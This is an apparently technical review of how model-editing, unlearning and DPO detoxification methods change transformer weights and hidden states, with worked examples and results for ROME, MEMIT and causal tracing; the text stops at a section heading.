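# Where model edits take effect inside a transformer, and how local different editing methods are

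## Transformer layers and four ways to say where an edit acts

Model editing changes particular facts or behaviours of a trained language model without retraining it from scratch. It is useful because retraining is expensive, and the text a model learned from goes out of date or turns out to contain errors, private details or dangerous instructions. Fact editing replaces one association with another, for example by changing who the model names as a country's president. Preference training makes a model more likely to give one kind of answer and less likely to give another, such as insults. Unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training data.

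Ideally, any edit changes only what it is meant to change. *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs* (Salehoof, Ramezani et al., 2025) describes fact editing as an attempt to make precise updates without affecting a model's general capabilities. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) gives a stricter standard for unlearning, which is that the edited model should be indistinguishable from one that never saw the unwanted data. One might expect an edit confined to a small part of the network to do less damage elsewhere. Testing this requires specifying where an edit acts, but researchers use that phrase to mean at least four different things.

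### The transformer as a running sum

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from those before it. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small and 32 in Llama-2-7B. Each layer consists of an attention module followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Neither module overwrites the vector. Each one computes something from it and adds the result:

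hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + bₗ

Here hₗ is the vector after layer l, aₗ is the output of the attention module, which takes hₗ₋₁ as input, and bₗ is the output of the MLP, which takes hₗ₋₁ + aₗ. Both modules first normalise their input, that is, rescale it to a standard size. The running total at a token position is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is a hidden state. After the last layer, a final normalisation and an output matrix convert the hidden state into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

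Attention is the only route by which information passes between token positions. Through it, the hidden state at the last word of a question can take in material from a name near the beginning. The MLP works on each position separately. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, set out a common way of taking it apart. The first part of the MLP compares the incoming vector with a set of stored patterns and produces a list of coefficients. The last matrix holds an equally long list of value vectors, and the output is their weighted sum:

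b = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ

The value vectors v are weights, so they are the same for every input, while the coefficients c vary with the input. When a coefficient is near zero, its value vector contributes almost nothing to the output. Hong and colleagues adopt the view that the value vectors hold much of a model's factual knowledge, while attention mostly moves and extracts it.

An MLP can therefore stop contributing an answer because its value vector has changed or because the coefficient has dropped. The coefficient depends on the incoming hidden state, so a change in an earlier layer can lower it without any change to the MLP's weights. A layer applies the same weights at every token position, so a weight edit applies to the whole text, though it may affect the hidden states mostly at one word.

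### Four senses of "where"

**The site of the loss.** Training lowers a number called the loss, and the designer of a method chooses where in the network to compute it. Output-level objectives, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), negative preference optimization (NPO) and gradient difference, use the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. Representation-level objectives use hidden states. For example, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the hidden states of unwanted text at one layer towards a random vector. Knowing where the loss is computed is not enough to determine what the training did.

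**The weights that change.** *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) compares the edited model after training with the reference model, a frozen copy from before the edit. It measures the relative distance between their weights in each layer. This is the size of the difference between the two sets of weights, divided by the size of the original weights. A weight distance of 0.01 means the change is one hundredth as large as the original weights.

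**The hidden states that drift.** Drift compares the hidden states that the two models produce on the same passage, so it needs input text, unlike weight distance. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues define it as one minus the cosine similarity of the two states at the same layer and token. It is 0 when the states point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a state that only doubled in size would show no drift. They plot drift on a grid of layers and tokens, which can show whether it is concentrated on particular words. Weight distance cannot show this.

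One way to say where an edit acts is to identify the layers that carry the new behaviour. Many hidden states may change without affecting the answer, so an experimenter has to undo or transplant some of these changes and watch the output to find out which ones matter.

These can lead to different conclusions about where a method acts, even within a single study. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues report that DPO and NPO changed the weights of late layers more than those of early ones. But on a sample toxic continuation, the drift from both methods was weak and spread over many layers and tokens.

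### How far a gradient reaches

For each weight, training computes a gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. A weight that played no part in producing the loss has a gradient of zero. The layers run in order, so the hidden state at layer L depends on layers 1 to L but not on later ones. A loss on that hidden state can therefore change only weights at or before L. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) states this limit for the forgetting loss in its unlearning method, which computes that loss at different layers for different inputs. A loss on the output depends on every layer, so it can change weights in all of them.

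The forgetting loss does not necessarily change every layer it can reach, because whoever runs the training may freeze most of the network. Lee and colleagues' implementation of RMU, for example, updates only the chosen layer and the two before it. Many objectives also contain a second term, which protects behaviour on a retain set (the data on which the model should stay the same) and can affect different layers. The retain term in TULIP compares hidden states at every layer, so the full objective can change layers that the forgetting loss cannot.

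We also can't tell from the label "representation-level" where an edit acts. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues' method, REPO, works on hidden states, but in their experiments it takes them from the last layer, so its gradient can reach every layer, as the gradient of an output loss can.

Gradients run backwards from the loss, so a loss computed on layer 5's output can change the weights of layers 1 to 5 but not those of later layers. The hidden states of later layers will usually still change, because changes in hidden states carry forward to the output. If training alters only the weights of layer 5, for example, layer 6 receives a different input and adds its own response to an already altered sum, and the same happens at each layer after it. Attention also carries the difference to later token positions.

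### Reading and transplanting hidden states

Two tools recur in studies of where an edit acts. The logit lens takes a hidden state from the middle of the network and sends it straight to the end, skipping the layers between. In the form that Kim and colleagues use, the token it finds at layer l is the one with the highest score in

W · norm(hₗ)

where norm is the model's final normalisation and W its output matrix. This costs almost nothing and requires no training. It does assume that the intermediate state already uses the coordinates that the output matrix expects. It is also purely observational: it can show that an answer is legible at layer 20 without showing that layers 21 onwards make any use of it.

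Activation patching intervenes on a model's hidden states. The experimenter runs one model on a text and stores a hidden state, then runs a second model on the same text, replacing its hidden state at the same layer and position with the stored one. If the second model's output changes, the replacement caused the change. The two runs can also use one model on two different inputs. Causal tracing, which researchers developed to locate facts, is a variant of this one-model method.

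Patching results depend on which values are copied and where they are placed. Lee and colleagues copy states from an unlearned model into the original to test whether those states still contain what the original needs to answer. Hong and colleagues do the reverse, restoring original values inside the unlearned model to see how much of the old behaviour returns. They also restore MLP coefficients, value vectors and attention outputs separately. Patching a whole hidden state tests the sum of what all layers up to that point have added, while patching one module's output tests something closer to a single contribution. Lee and colleagues tried four patching locations within the layer, and the full hidden state had the largest effect at every layer.

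The logit lens and patching can give very different results. Lee and colleagues tested one answer, "historical fiction", in a model that had learned to prefer "I don't know" to its original answers about invented authors. They scored erasure from 0 (the knowledge is intact) to 1 (as absent as in a model that never saw the data). The logit lens gave 0.801 and patching gave 0.209. From layer 7 to layer 13 the lens showed complete erasure, while patching never went above 0.230 at the layers they list. The two scores must agree at the last layer, where both were 0.254, because only the normalisation and the output matrix come after it, so the two procedures become the same calculation.

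The proposed explanation is that unlearning had rotated or distorted the intermediate states, so the fixed output matrix could no longer decode them, although the remaining layers of the original model could. This single example was chosen to explain a mechanism and does not show how often the problem arises, but it does show that a blank reading from the logit lens does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

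### A four-layer example

A small network makes the differences easier to see. It has one token position, hidden states of two numbers, and four layers that each add (1, 0), so the unedited states are (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) and (4, 0). The first edit makes layer 2 add an extra (0, 1), and we assume that layers 3 and 4 still add (1, 0) whatever they receive. The second edit spreads the same total over all four layers, so each adds an extra (0, 0.25).

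| Layer | Unedited state | One-layer edit | Drift | Spread edit | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0.25) | 0.030 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | 0.106 | (2, 0.5) | 0.030 |
| 3 | (3, 0) | (3, 1) | 0.051 | (3, 0.75) | 0.030 |
| 4 | (4, 0) | (4, 1) | 0.030 | (4, 1) | 0.030 |

The one-layer edit changes the weights of a single layer. Every state from layer 2 onwards then differs by exactly the same vector, (0, 1), so the edit reaches the output at full size. Drift still falls from about 0.106 to 0.051 to 0.030, because the stream grows and the same addition turns a longer vector through a smaller angle. A reader who saw only the drift column would wrongly conclude that the edit fades on its way to the output.

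The example assumes the growth, and it also assumes that layers 3 and 4 do not respond to the changed input. Real layers do respond, and may amplify the change or cancel part of it.

A small drift can also change the model's answer. Suppose the output matrix scores an old answer with the vector (1, 0) and a new answer with (0, 5). (We can leave out the final normalisation because it rescales both scores equally, which doesn't change which is higher.) Before the edit, the old answer scores 4 and the new one scores 0. Afterwards, they score 4 and 5, so the model's answer flips even though the last hidden state has drifted by only 0.030.

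The spread edit ends in the same final state and gives the same answer, but it changes the weights in all four layers, with equal drift in each. When the one-layer edit is tested by patching, copying the edited state at layer 2, 3 or 4 into the unedited model flips the answer, and copying layer 1 does nothing. For the spread edit, copying layer 3 leads to a final state of (4, 0.75) and scores of 4 and 3.75, so the old answer remains. Only copying layer 4 flips the answer. Counting flips would therefore locate the spread edit in the last layer, although every layer contributed equally.

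Measuring the scores themselves would have shown them rising steadily from layer to layer. Published studies differ in what they measure. Lee and colleagues record changes in log-probability, while Kim and colleagues check whether the expected token ranks first.

### Side effects, and the word "deep"

Behavioural locality, which some papers call specificity, is the degree to which an edit leaves answers to unrelated prompts unchanged. None of the four senses of "where" determines it. If layer 2 in the example adds its (0, 1) on every prompt, an edit confined to one layer could disturb every answer the model gives. An edit that changes every layer might have almost no effect unless the prompt mentions one particular person. Whether concentrated edits disturb unrelated behaviour less therefore has to be measured by asking unrelated questions. Hong and colleagues use BLEU, a score for overlap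 in wording, to compare a model's answers before and after unlearning. An average on a general benchmark is a looser check, since accuracy can stay level while many individual answers change.

The terminology is also inconsistent. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, Hong and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues use "deeper" for the layers nearest the output. Lee and colleagues use "depth" for how far unlearning penetrates a model's internals, as opposed to only changing its output. Two papers can therefore each praise a method for making "deep" changes and mean opposite things. Calling layers near the input "early" and layers near the output "late" avoids this confusion.

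Confusion of this kind runs through the whole literature on where models keep knowledge, and a good part of it disappears once a claim spells out the following:

- what fact, skill or behaviour is at issue, and which prompts test for it;
- whether the claim is that one can read the knowledge off certain units, that intervening on them changes behaviour, or that changing weights there is enough to alter the knowledge;
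- which units it concerns, such as neurons, whole layers, directions in a hidden state or a region of the weights;
- how many units it allows, and how it counts them;
- what procedure produced the measurement.

Hong and colleagues' experiments illustrate a full statement of where an edit acts. They test ten well-known concepts per model, with ten questions on each, and follow the next 30 tokens of the answer. Their claim is about intervention, since they restore MLP coefficients, value vectors and attention outputs in windows of five consecutive layers and measure how closely the logits return to those of the original model. Nobody can rank a result in windows of five layers as more or less local than a result in, say, two thousand neurons without some way to convert between the two units.

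Evidence for one kind of claim does not automatically support another. A probe may be able to decode an answer from layer 10 even if the model doesn't use it there. A successful edit to layer 10's weights shows that editing this layer can change the answer, but the same may be true of many other layers. To show that layer 10 is special, an experimenter has to try the same kind of edit elsewhere, changing the same number of weights and using the same tests, and find that it works less well.

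## Rewriting one fact in chosen layers: ROME and MEMIT

Researchers have come closest to running that comparison in fact editing. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the hidden states that matter most when a model recalls a fact, then rewrote the weights that produce them. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one matrix in one layer. MEMIT, a later method from the same group, spreads the change over several layers. Both methods choose their layers using causal tracing, which has since turned out to be a poor guide to which layer to edit.

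### Causal tracing step by step

Meng and colleagues treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, its location and Seattle. The prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object. Causal tracing runs the model on this prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the experimenter stores every hidden state.
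2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, so the model loses information about the subject and will probably get the answer wrong.
3. The restoration run starts from the same noisy input, but at one layer and one token the experimenter puts the clean hidden state back. Everything after that point runs normally.

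The indirect effect of a hidden state is the probability of the right answer in the restoration run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Repeating the restoration for every layer and token shows where the answer can be recovered. In one example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so restoring a state that carried everything the model needed would have an indirect effect of about 0.92.

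Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. The new finding was a peak at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring a single hidden state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Late-layer states at the last token of the prompt also had strong effects, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there.

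They then restored the outputs of MLPs and attention modules separately. At the last subject token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more. (Tracing of this kind usually restores several adjacent layers at once, so it picks out a region and not an exact layer.)

A further test restored a hidden state at the subject token while holding the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. States in the earliest layers lost their effect, which means that their effect had depended on the MLPs after them. The effect of states in higher layers depended little on those MLPs. Holding the attention modules to their corrupted outputs did not produce this pattern.

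From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take in an encoding of the subject and add stored information about it, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well, which would make the exact layer unimportant.

### ROME's update and how it leaks

ROME edits the last matrix of one MLP. The columns of this matrix, W, are the value vectors. The MLP's output is Wk, where the coefficients c₁, c₂, … form the vector k. Meng and colleagues call k the key and the whole output the value, so a "value" here is a weighted sum of many value vectors.

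To find the key for the Space Needle, they put the name after 50 short random texts, record the coefficients at its last token and average them. Call the result kₑ. Next, gradient descent searches for an output vector vₑ that makes the model predict the new object, say Paris, when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. An extra term penalises any change in what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a", so that the tower does not turn into something else along the way. No weights have changed yet. The edit itself is a formula:

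W_new = W + (vₑ − Wkₑ)(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

C is the covariance of keys (without subtracting their mean), which Meng and colleagues estimate from a sample of Wikipedia text. The added matrix has rank one, so it changes the output only along one direction, vₑ − Wkₑ. The new matrix maps kₑ exactly to vₑ and, among all matrices that do so, has the smallest squared error on the other keys.

The error on those other keys is rarely zero. Multiplying the formula by an unrelated key k shows that its output moves by the same vector, vₑ − Wkₑ, scaled by

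share(k) = kₑᵀC⁻¹k / kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ

For example, suppose each key has two numbers, C is the identity matrix and kₑ = (1, 0). The unrelated key (0.6, 0.8) then has a share of 0.6, so it receives 60% of a change meant for a different subject.

Now suppose that (0.6, 0.8) is very common in the Wikipedia sample, so that C is the identity plus nine times the matrix this key forms with itself. Its rows are then (4.24, 4.32) and (4.32, 6.76), and the shares become:

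| Key | Share with identity C | Share when (0.6, 0.8) is common |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | 100% | 100% |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 60% | 9% |
| (0.6, −0.8) | 60% | 111% |

Multiplying by C⁻¹ turns the update away from directions that many keys share, which cuts the leak into the common key from 60% to 9%. It also makes the rare key (0.6, −0.8) move further than the edited subject does. The new update is about 19% larger, so in this example the edit with the larger weight distance does less damage to ordinary text. How well this works for a real model depends on whether the Wikipedia sample resembles the text it later receives.

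### What the ROME experiments compared

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for a model to adopt, to measure leakage. Each statement comes with paraphrases and with prompts about neighbours, which are other subjects that share the original object. If an edit makes the model place Paris outside France, for example, the model should still place Marseille in France. The table gives the percentage of successes on 7,500 edits of GPT-2 XL. The model succeeds on the edited statement and its paraphrases when it gives the new object a higher probability than the original, and on neighbours when it does the reverse.

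| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |

The fine-tuning baseline also changed only one layer, yet it scored 35 points below ROME on neighbours. The gap was wider on GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, where fine-tuning scored 10.3 and ROME scored 78.9. Changing only one layer was evidently not enough to protect the neighbours. ROME's covariance term is an obvious candidate for what protected them, although this comparison does not isolate its effect. Limiting the size of the weight change in fine-tuning protected neighbours fairly well, but the edit then often failed on paraphrases.

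The results also depend on the test. On an older dataset, zsRE, every method left accuracy on unrelated facts within about a point of the unedited model. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the test prompts, which covered such a wide range of facts that few were close enough to the edited subject to be affected. In their human evaluation, fifteen volunteers found ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than that of the limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent, a drawback the automatic scores did not show.

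Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at every combination of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last subject token. Generalisation peaked at layer 18, near the tracing peak, and edits at earlier or later tokens generalised badly, changed facts about neighbouring subjects, or both. They took this as confirmation that tracing had found the right place. But they compared averages over many facts, which can't show whether you can find where to edit a particular fact by tracing it.

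### MEMIT: the same idea over several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues wanted to insert thousands at once (*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, 2022). They repeated causal tracing on GPT-J, found that MLPs in several consecutive layers took part in recall, and chose to edit layers 3 to 8.

For each fact, MEMIT first uses gradient descent to find a target hidden state at layer 8, the last of these layers. This is a hidden state at the last subject token that would make the model give the new answer. MEMIT then edits the layers one at a time, from layer 3 to layer 8, to close the gap between the current hidden state and the target. Layer 3 should close one sixth of the gap, layer 4 one fifth of what remains, layer 5 one quarter of what then remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. If every layer closes its full share, each contributes an equal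 sixth, as in the spread edit of the four-layer example. MEMIT recomputes the hidden states after each step, because a change in layer 3 alters the keys in layer 4.

Within a layer, the update for a whole batch of facts is

Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K are the new keys, those of R are the output changes they should receive, and C₀ is the key covariance multiplied by a large constant, typically 15,000. Raising the constant protects old associations at the expense of new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies the main difference in objective between the methods: ROME requires the new key to map exactly to its target, while MEMIT only minimises the squared error.

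For a single edit, this softer requirement makes the update smaller without changing its direction. In the toy example, with C₀ equal to the identity, the edited key (1, 0) receives half of the requested change. The unrelated key (0.6, 0.8) receives 30%, which is still 60% as much as the edited key. Later layers can make up the shortfall on the edited subject, because each layer's update is calculated from the gap that remains.

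After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT succeeded on 98.9% of edited prompts and 88.6% of paraphrases. The model still favoured the right answer on 73.7% of neighbour prompts, compared with 83.5% before editing. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three measures. It worked well up to 10 edits but had begun to degrade by 32. With only a few edits, ROME generalised better than MEMIT but disturbed neighbour prompts slightly more.

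The experiment doesn't show how much spreading an edit over six layers contributes to its safety, because MEMIT differs from ROME in two other ways. MEMIT solved for all 10,000 facts together, while ROME inserted them one at a time without accounting for earlier edits. MEMIT's softer requirement may also have helped.

### Does tracing a fact show where to edit it?

Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 individual CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each fact through the MLP layers in windows of five. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then applied ROME to each fact at nine different layers and recorded a rewrite score, which is the gain in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible gain.

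Hase and colleagues found that tracing is a poor guide to where edits work best. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect in a layer and the success of an edit there was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero in most layers. They also regressed the rewrite score on the choice of layer and the tracing effect. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variance. Layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

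Much of the 94.7% of variance that layer explains probably comes from ROME's failure at the last layer, since its average rewrite score was above 96% at every other layer tested. That also left little variation for tracing to explain. But even on paraphrases, where layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in ROME's success and left more to explain, tracing added only 2.4 points.

Another possible objection is that tracing and editing are different problems, since tracing restores a true answer from a noisy input, while ROME installs a false answer on a clean one. Hase and colleagues therefore changed the editing problem in stages to make it more like tracing, and tested each version with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, on one layer and on five.

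| Editing problem | What the edit tries to do | Variance explained by layer | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Install a false answer | 68–95% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Install the answer that the noisy input produced | 7–75% | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Lower the probability of the true answer | 64–93% | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Raise the probability of the true answer | 38–91% | 1.1 points |
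| Fact forcing | Produce the true answer from a noisy input | 35–70% | 3.2 points |

Tracing helped most in fact forcing, but only with fine-tuning, where it added 2.7 points for one layer and 3.2 for five. The effect is statistically significant but small. Hase and colleagues attribute it to the noisy input, since changing the target or the direction of training made little difference in the other versions. The one case where tracing informs editing therefore has little practical use, because nobody needs to edit a model to answer correctly when the subject is scrambled.

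The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE, and when facts were located by setting MLP outputs to zero. It held even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where one would most expect tracing to help. But both models are small by current standards, and the tests cover short English statements of fact. Unlearning needs its own tests of localization, although the failure on fact erasure is not encouraging.

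In their data on error injection, the choice of layer largely determined whether an edit took hold but barely predicted whether it would disturb a particular neighbour. It explained between 0.4% and 1.4% of the variance in how well neighbours kept their answers. A separate measure compared how well the model predicted its own earlier descriptions of the subject before and after the edit. Later layers were generally better places to edit on this measure, roughly the reverse of the pattern for the other scores.

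The inference from "this fact has its strongest tracing effect at layer 17" to "edit layer 17" does not hold. The tracing measurements are still valid, since they concern which states carry the information during a run. The preference for editing at the last subject token is also still supported, because Meng and colleagues' edits worked better there on average, though Hase and colleagues note that nobody had checked this for individual facts as they had for layers.

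Hase and colleagues suggest that editing works in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored because an edit in one layer can override what many other layers add. Under this hypothesis, which is still unconfirmed, many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. This is close to the original conjecture about interchangeable middle layers. Meng and colleagues cite a 2021 study of BERT, an older transformer, for the finding that layers can change places with little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite the same study for the opposite claim, that arbitrary swaps do damage.

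### From the subject token to the answer

ROME and MEMIT change the hidden state at the end of the subject's name, but the model predicts the answer at the end of the prompt. If an edit places the Space Needle in Paris and the prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", the edited MLP adds its new output at the last token of "Needle". The residual stream carries that output up through the layers at the same position. Attention then copies the information to "downtown", where the final hidden state favours "Paris".

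In an ordinary language model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The last token of the name is therefore the first position with access to the whole name, but it has no access to later words such as "is in downtown". The key and the change that the MLP adds are the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the tower's city or its height. For the edit to be specific, later layers must use the new information only when the prompt is about location. This is why ROME needs its extra term to preserve what the subject is.

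Diffusion language models don't have this restriction, because they fill in masked tokens using attention that looks both ways. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), ROME-style edits to one such model, LLaDA-8B, succeeded at least 97.5% of the time even when made at the first subject token or averaged over the whole name. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), MEMIT still worked best at the last subject token, but it also worked well at the first and much less well after the name. Editing at the subject therefore still matters in these models, but the need to edit at its last token in other models owes much to one-way attention.

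Edits can also work in attention. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that strengthening a chosen component of attention moved the tokens it promotes in 88 to 91% of trials. However, this took roughly eight times the strength that an MLP unit needed, and it worked only at scattered depths. Attention's output at a position is a mixture drawn from other positions, which dilutes the change. On this evidence, MLPs remain a sensible default for edits.

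### When the old answer comes back

Since the edit leaves most of the route to the answer unchanged, other parts of the model may still produce the old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the old one when certain text precedes the prompt. In one of their tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, models edited with ROME and MEMIT gave the new answer to every plain prompt, but returned to the old answer in 55% and 53% of cases, respectively, when the extra text was added. They had selected test cases in which such reversals occur, so these figures don't estimate the rate for edits in general.

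To find the cause, they ran the edited model on a plain prompt and on one that triggers the old answer, then copied hidden states from the triggering run into the plain one. The results pointed to two places where the problem arises. Copying early-layer states at the last subject token lowered the probability of the new answer, and copying late-layer states at the last token of the prompt made the old answer more likely than the new one.

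The early subject states seem to fail to build up the new answer. Between about layers 5 and 15, the logit lens gave the new answer a lower probability in the triggering run than in the plain run. But the old answer still ranked below the new one in those layers, so Xie and colleagues conclude that these states hold little of the old knowledge. That conclusion is less secure than the patching result, because the logit lens can miss information that later layers can use.

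The old answer comes in through attention in the late layers. Each attention module has several heads that work in parallel, and Xie and colleagues used the logit lens to find heads whose output favoured the old answer. Setting those heads to zero in the ROME-edited model lowered the old answer's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new one's from 16.5% to 20.7%. But the old answer remained more probable than the new one in all six combinations of model and method they tested, so something besides these heads must also contribute.

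An edit to the early MLPs does not change the weights of these heads. But the result does not prove that the heads store the old fact, because the triggering text refers to the old answer, and a head that only copies from the text would also favour it. Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) report in *The Tokens Remember* that edits can also depend on how the subject is split into tokens.

### Many edits in a row

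In practice, corrections arrive one after another, so each edit starts from weights that earlier edits have already changed. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes making up to 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, one at a time. Neighbour scores declined steadily under both ROME and MEMIT, even though MEMIT spreads each change over several layers. ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did.

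Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, trace the damage to the growth of the edited weights. They compare editors by how each update treats the ones before it:

- A history-agnostic editor protects only the original keys. Each edit can add a change of similar size, so the bound on the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits.
- A history-regularised editor adds all earlier edited keys to the covariance. This term grows with every edit, so the t-th change is at most about 1/t as large as the first. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows like a logarithm, and so does the bound.
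- Their own batch-equivalent editor also revises the earlier changes, so that after every edit the weights match what a single joint solution would have given. The bound is then a constant.

These worst-case limits assume that keys and requested changes stay within a fixed size. This assumption fails near collapse, and the weights can then grow extremely fast.

Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits, one at a time, to each of four models, including GPT-J and Qwen3-8B. History-agnostic editors, which ignore earlier edits, usually degraded within a few hundred edits, while history-regularised ones lasted for thousands. With the history-regularised version of MEMIT, the weights grew sharply at around 6,000 edits, as accuracy on a sentiment test fell. Trimming each update after computing it let a history-agnostic editor last only a few hundred edits longer.

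The batch-equivalent version of MEMIT held up much better. On Qwen3-8B, its success rate on CounterFact was 98.8% after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000. Over the same range, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5% to 70.5%, and behavioural locality fell from only 11.3% to 8.8%. The low locality scores are hard to interpret because the table has no row for the unedited model. But locality lost about a fifth of its value while MMLU accuracy lost less than a thirtieth, so checking MMLU alone would miss most of the decline.

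All of these versions of MEMIT edit the same layers of a given model, so their lifespans differ because of how they combine updates, not where they put them. The constant bound holds only for one edited layer, or for several layers whose targets are independent, whereas in ordinary MEMIT a change in one layer alters the keys in the next. Liu and colleagues report that their method still performs well in that case, though it may no longer match the joint solution. The edited weights also grow unevenly across layers. Between the 1,000th and the 10,000th CounterFact edit on Qwen3-8B, their size rose by 25% in layer 4 but only 4% in layer 6.

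## Preference training against toxic text: where DPO changes a model

Preference training uses pairs of responses, one better than the other, and gradient descent determines which weights change, whereas ROME and MEMIT edit layers chosen in advance. Two detailed studies of how preference training changes a model look at toxic text, such as the insults, slurs and sexual remarks that a model learns from its training data. Both use direct preference optimization (DPO), which is also used as an unlearning method and as a baseline in later work on detoxification. The studies reach different conclusions about whether DPO works mainly by suppressing a few toxic units. Two other papers, on preference tuning more broadly, differ on which layers account for the change.

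### The DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. Each training example has a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, and the loss for that example is

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to a whole response, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the frozen reference model. Each logarithm measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale of the comparison.

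At the start of training the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the clean response and halves that of the toxic one. The bracket becomes log 4, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.626. The loss would fall by the same amount if the clean response became half as likely and the toxic one an eighth as likely, because it depends only on how much the clean response's probability changes relative to the toxic one's.

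The reference model comes from an older approach, in which a reward model scores responses and training raises the score while penalising any drift in the output probabilities. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation. For a reward r, the best model under such a penalty is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r gives β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another, which leaves the expression inside σ. DPO thus builds in the penalty without training a reward model. But the penalty concerns output probabilities, and it places no direct limit on how far the weights of any layer may move.

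The DPO loss does not single out the tokens that make a response objectionable. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and *GAW-PO* (2026) points out that standard DPO gives every token in that sum the same weight. Some tokens still have no effect on the loss. If both responses begin "She is a" and then diverge, the shared opening cancels out because the model gives it the same probability in both. After that point the contexts differ, so a word that appears in both responses cancels only in part. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) offers this cancellation as one reason why DPO tends to change few parameters, although the argument relies on a linear approximation of the network.

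The DPO loss isn't specific to any layer either, since its gradient reaches every layer that isn't frozen. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025) applies DPO to the first, middle or last third of the layers. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) freezes every original layer and uses the same loss to train a single added one. When nothing is frozen, finding where DPO acts requires comparing the model before and after training.

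### Toxic neurons that stay in place

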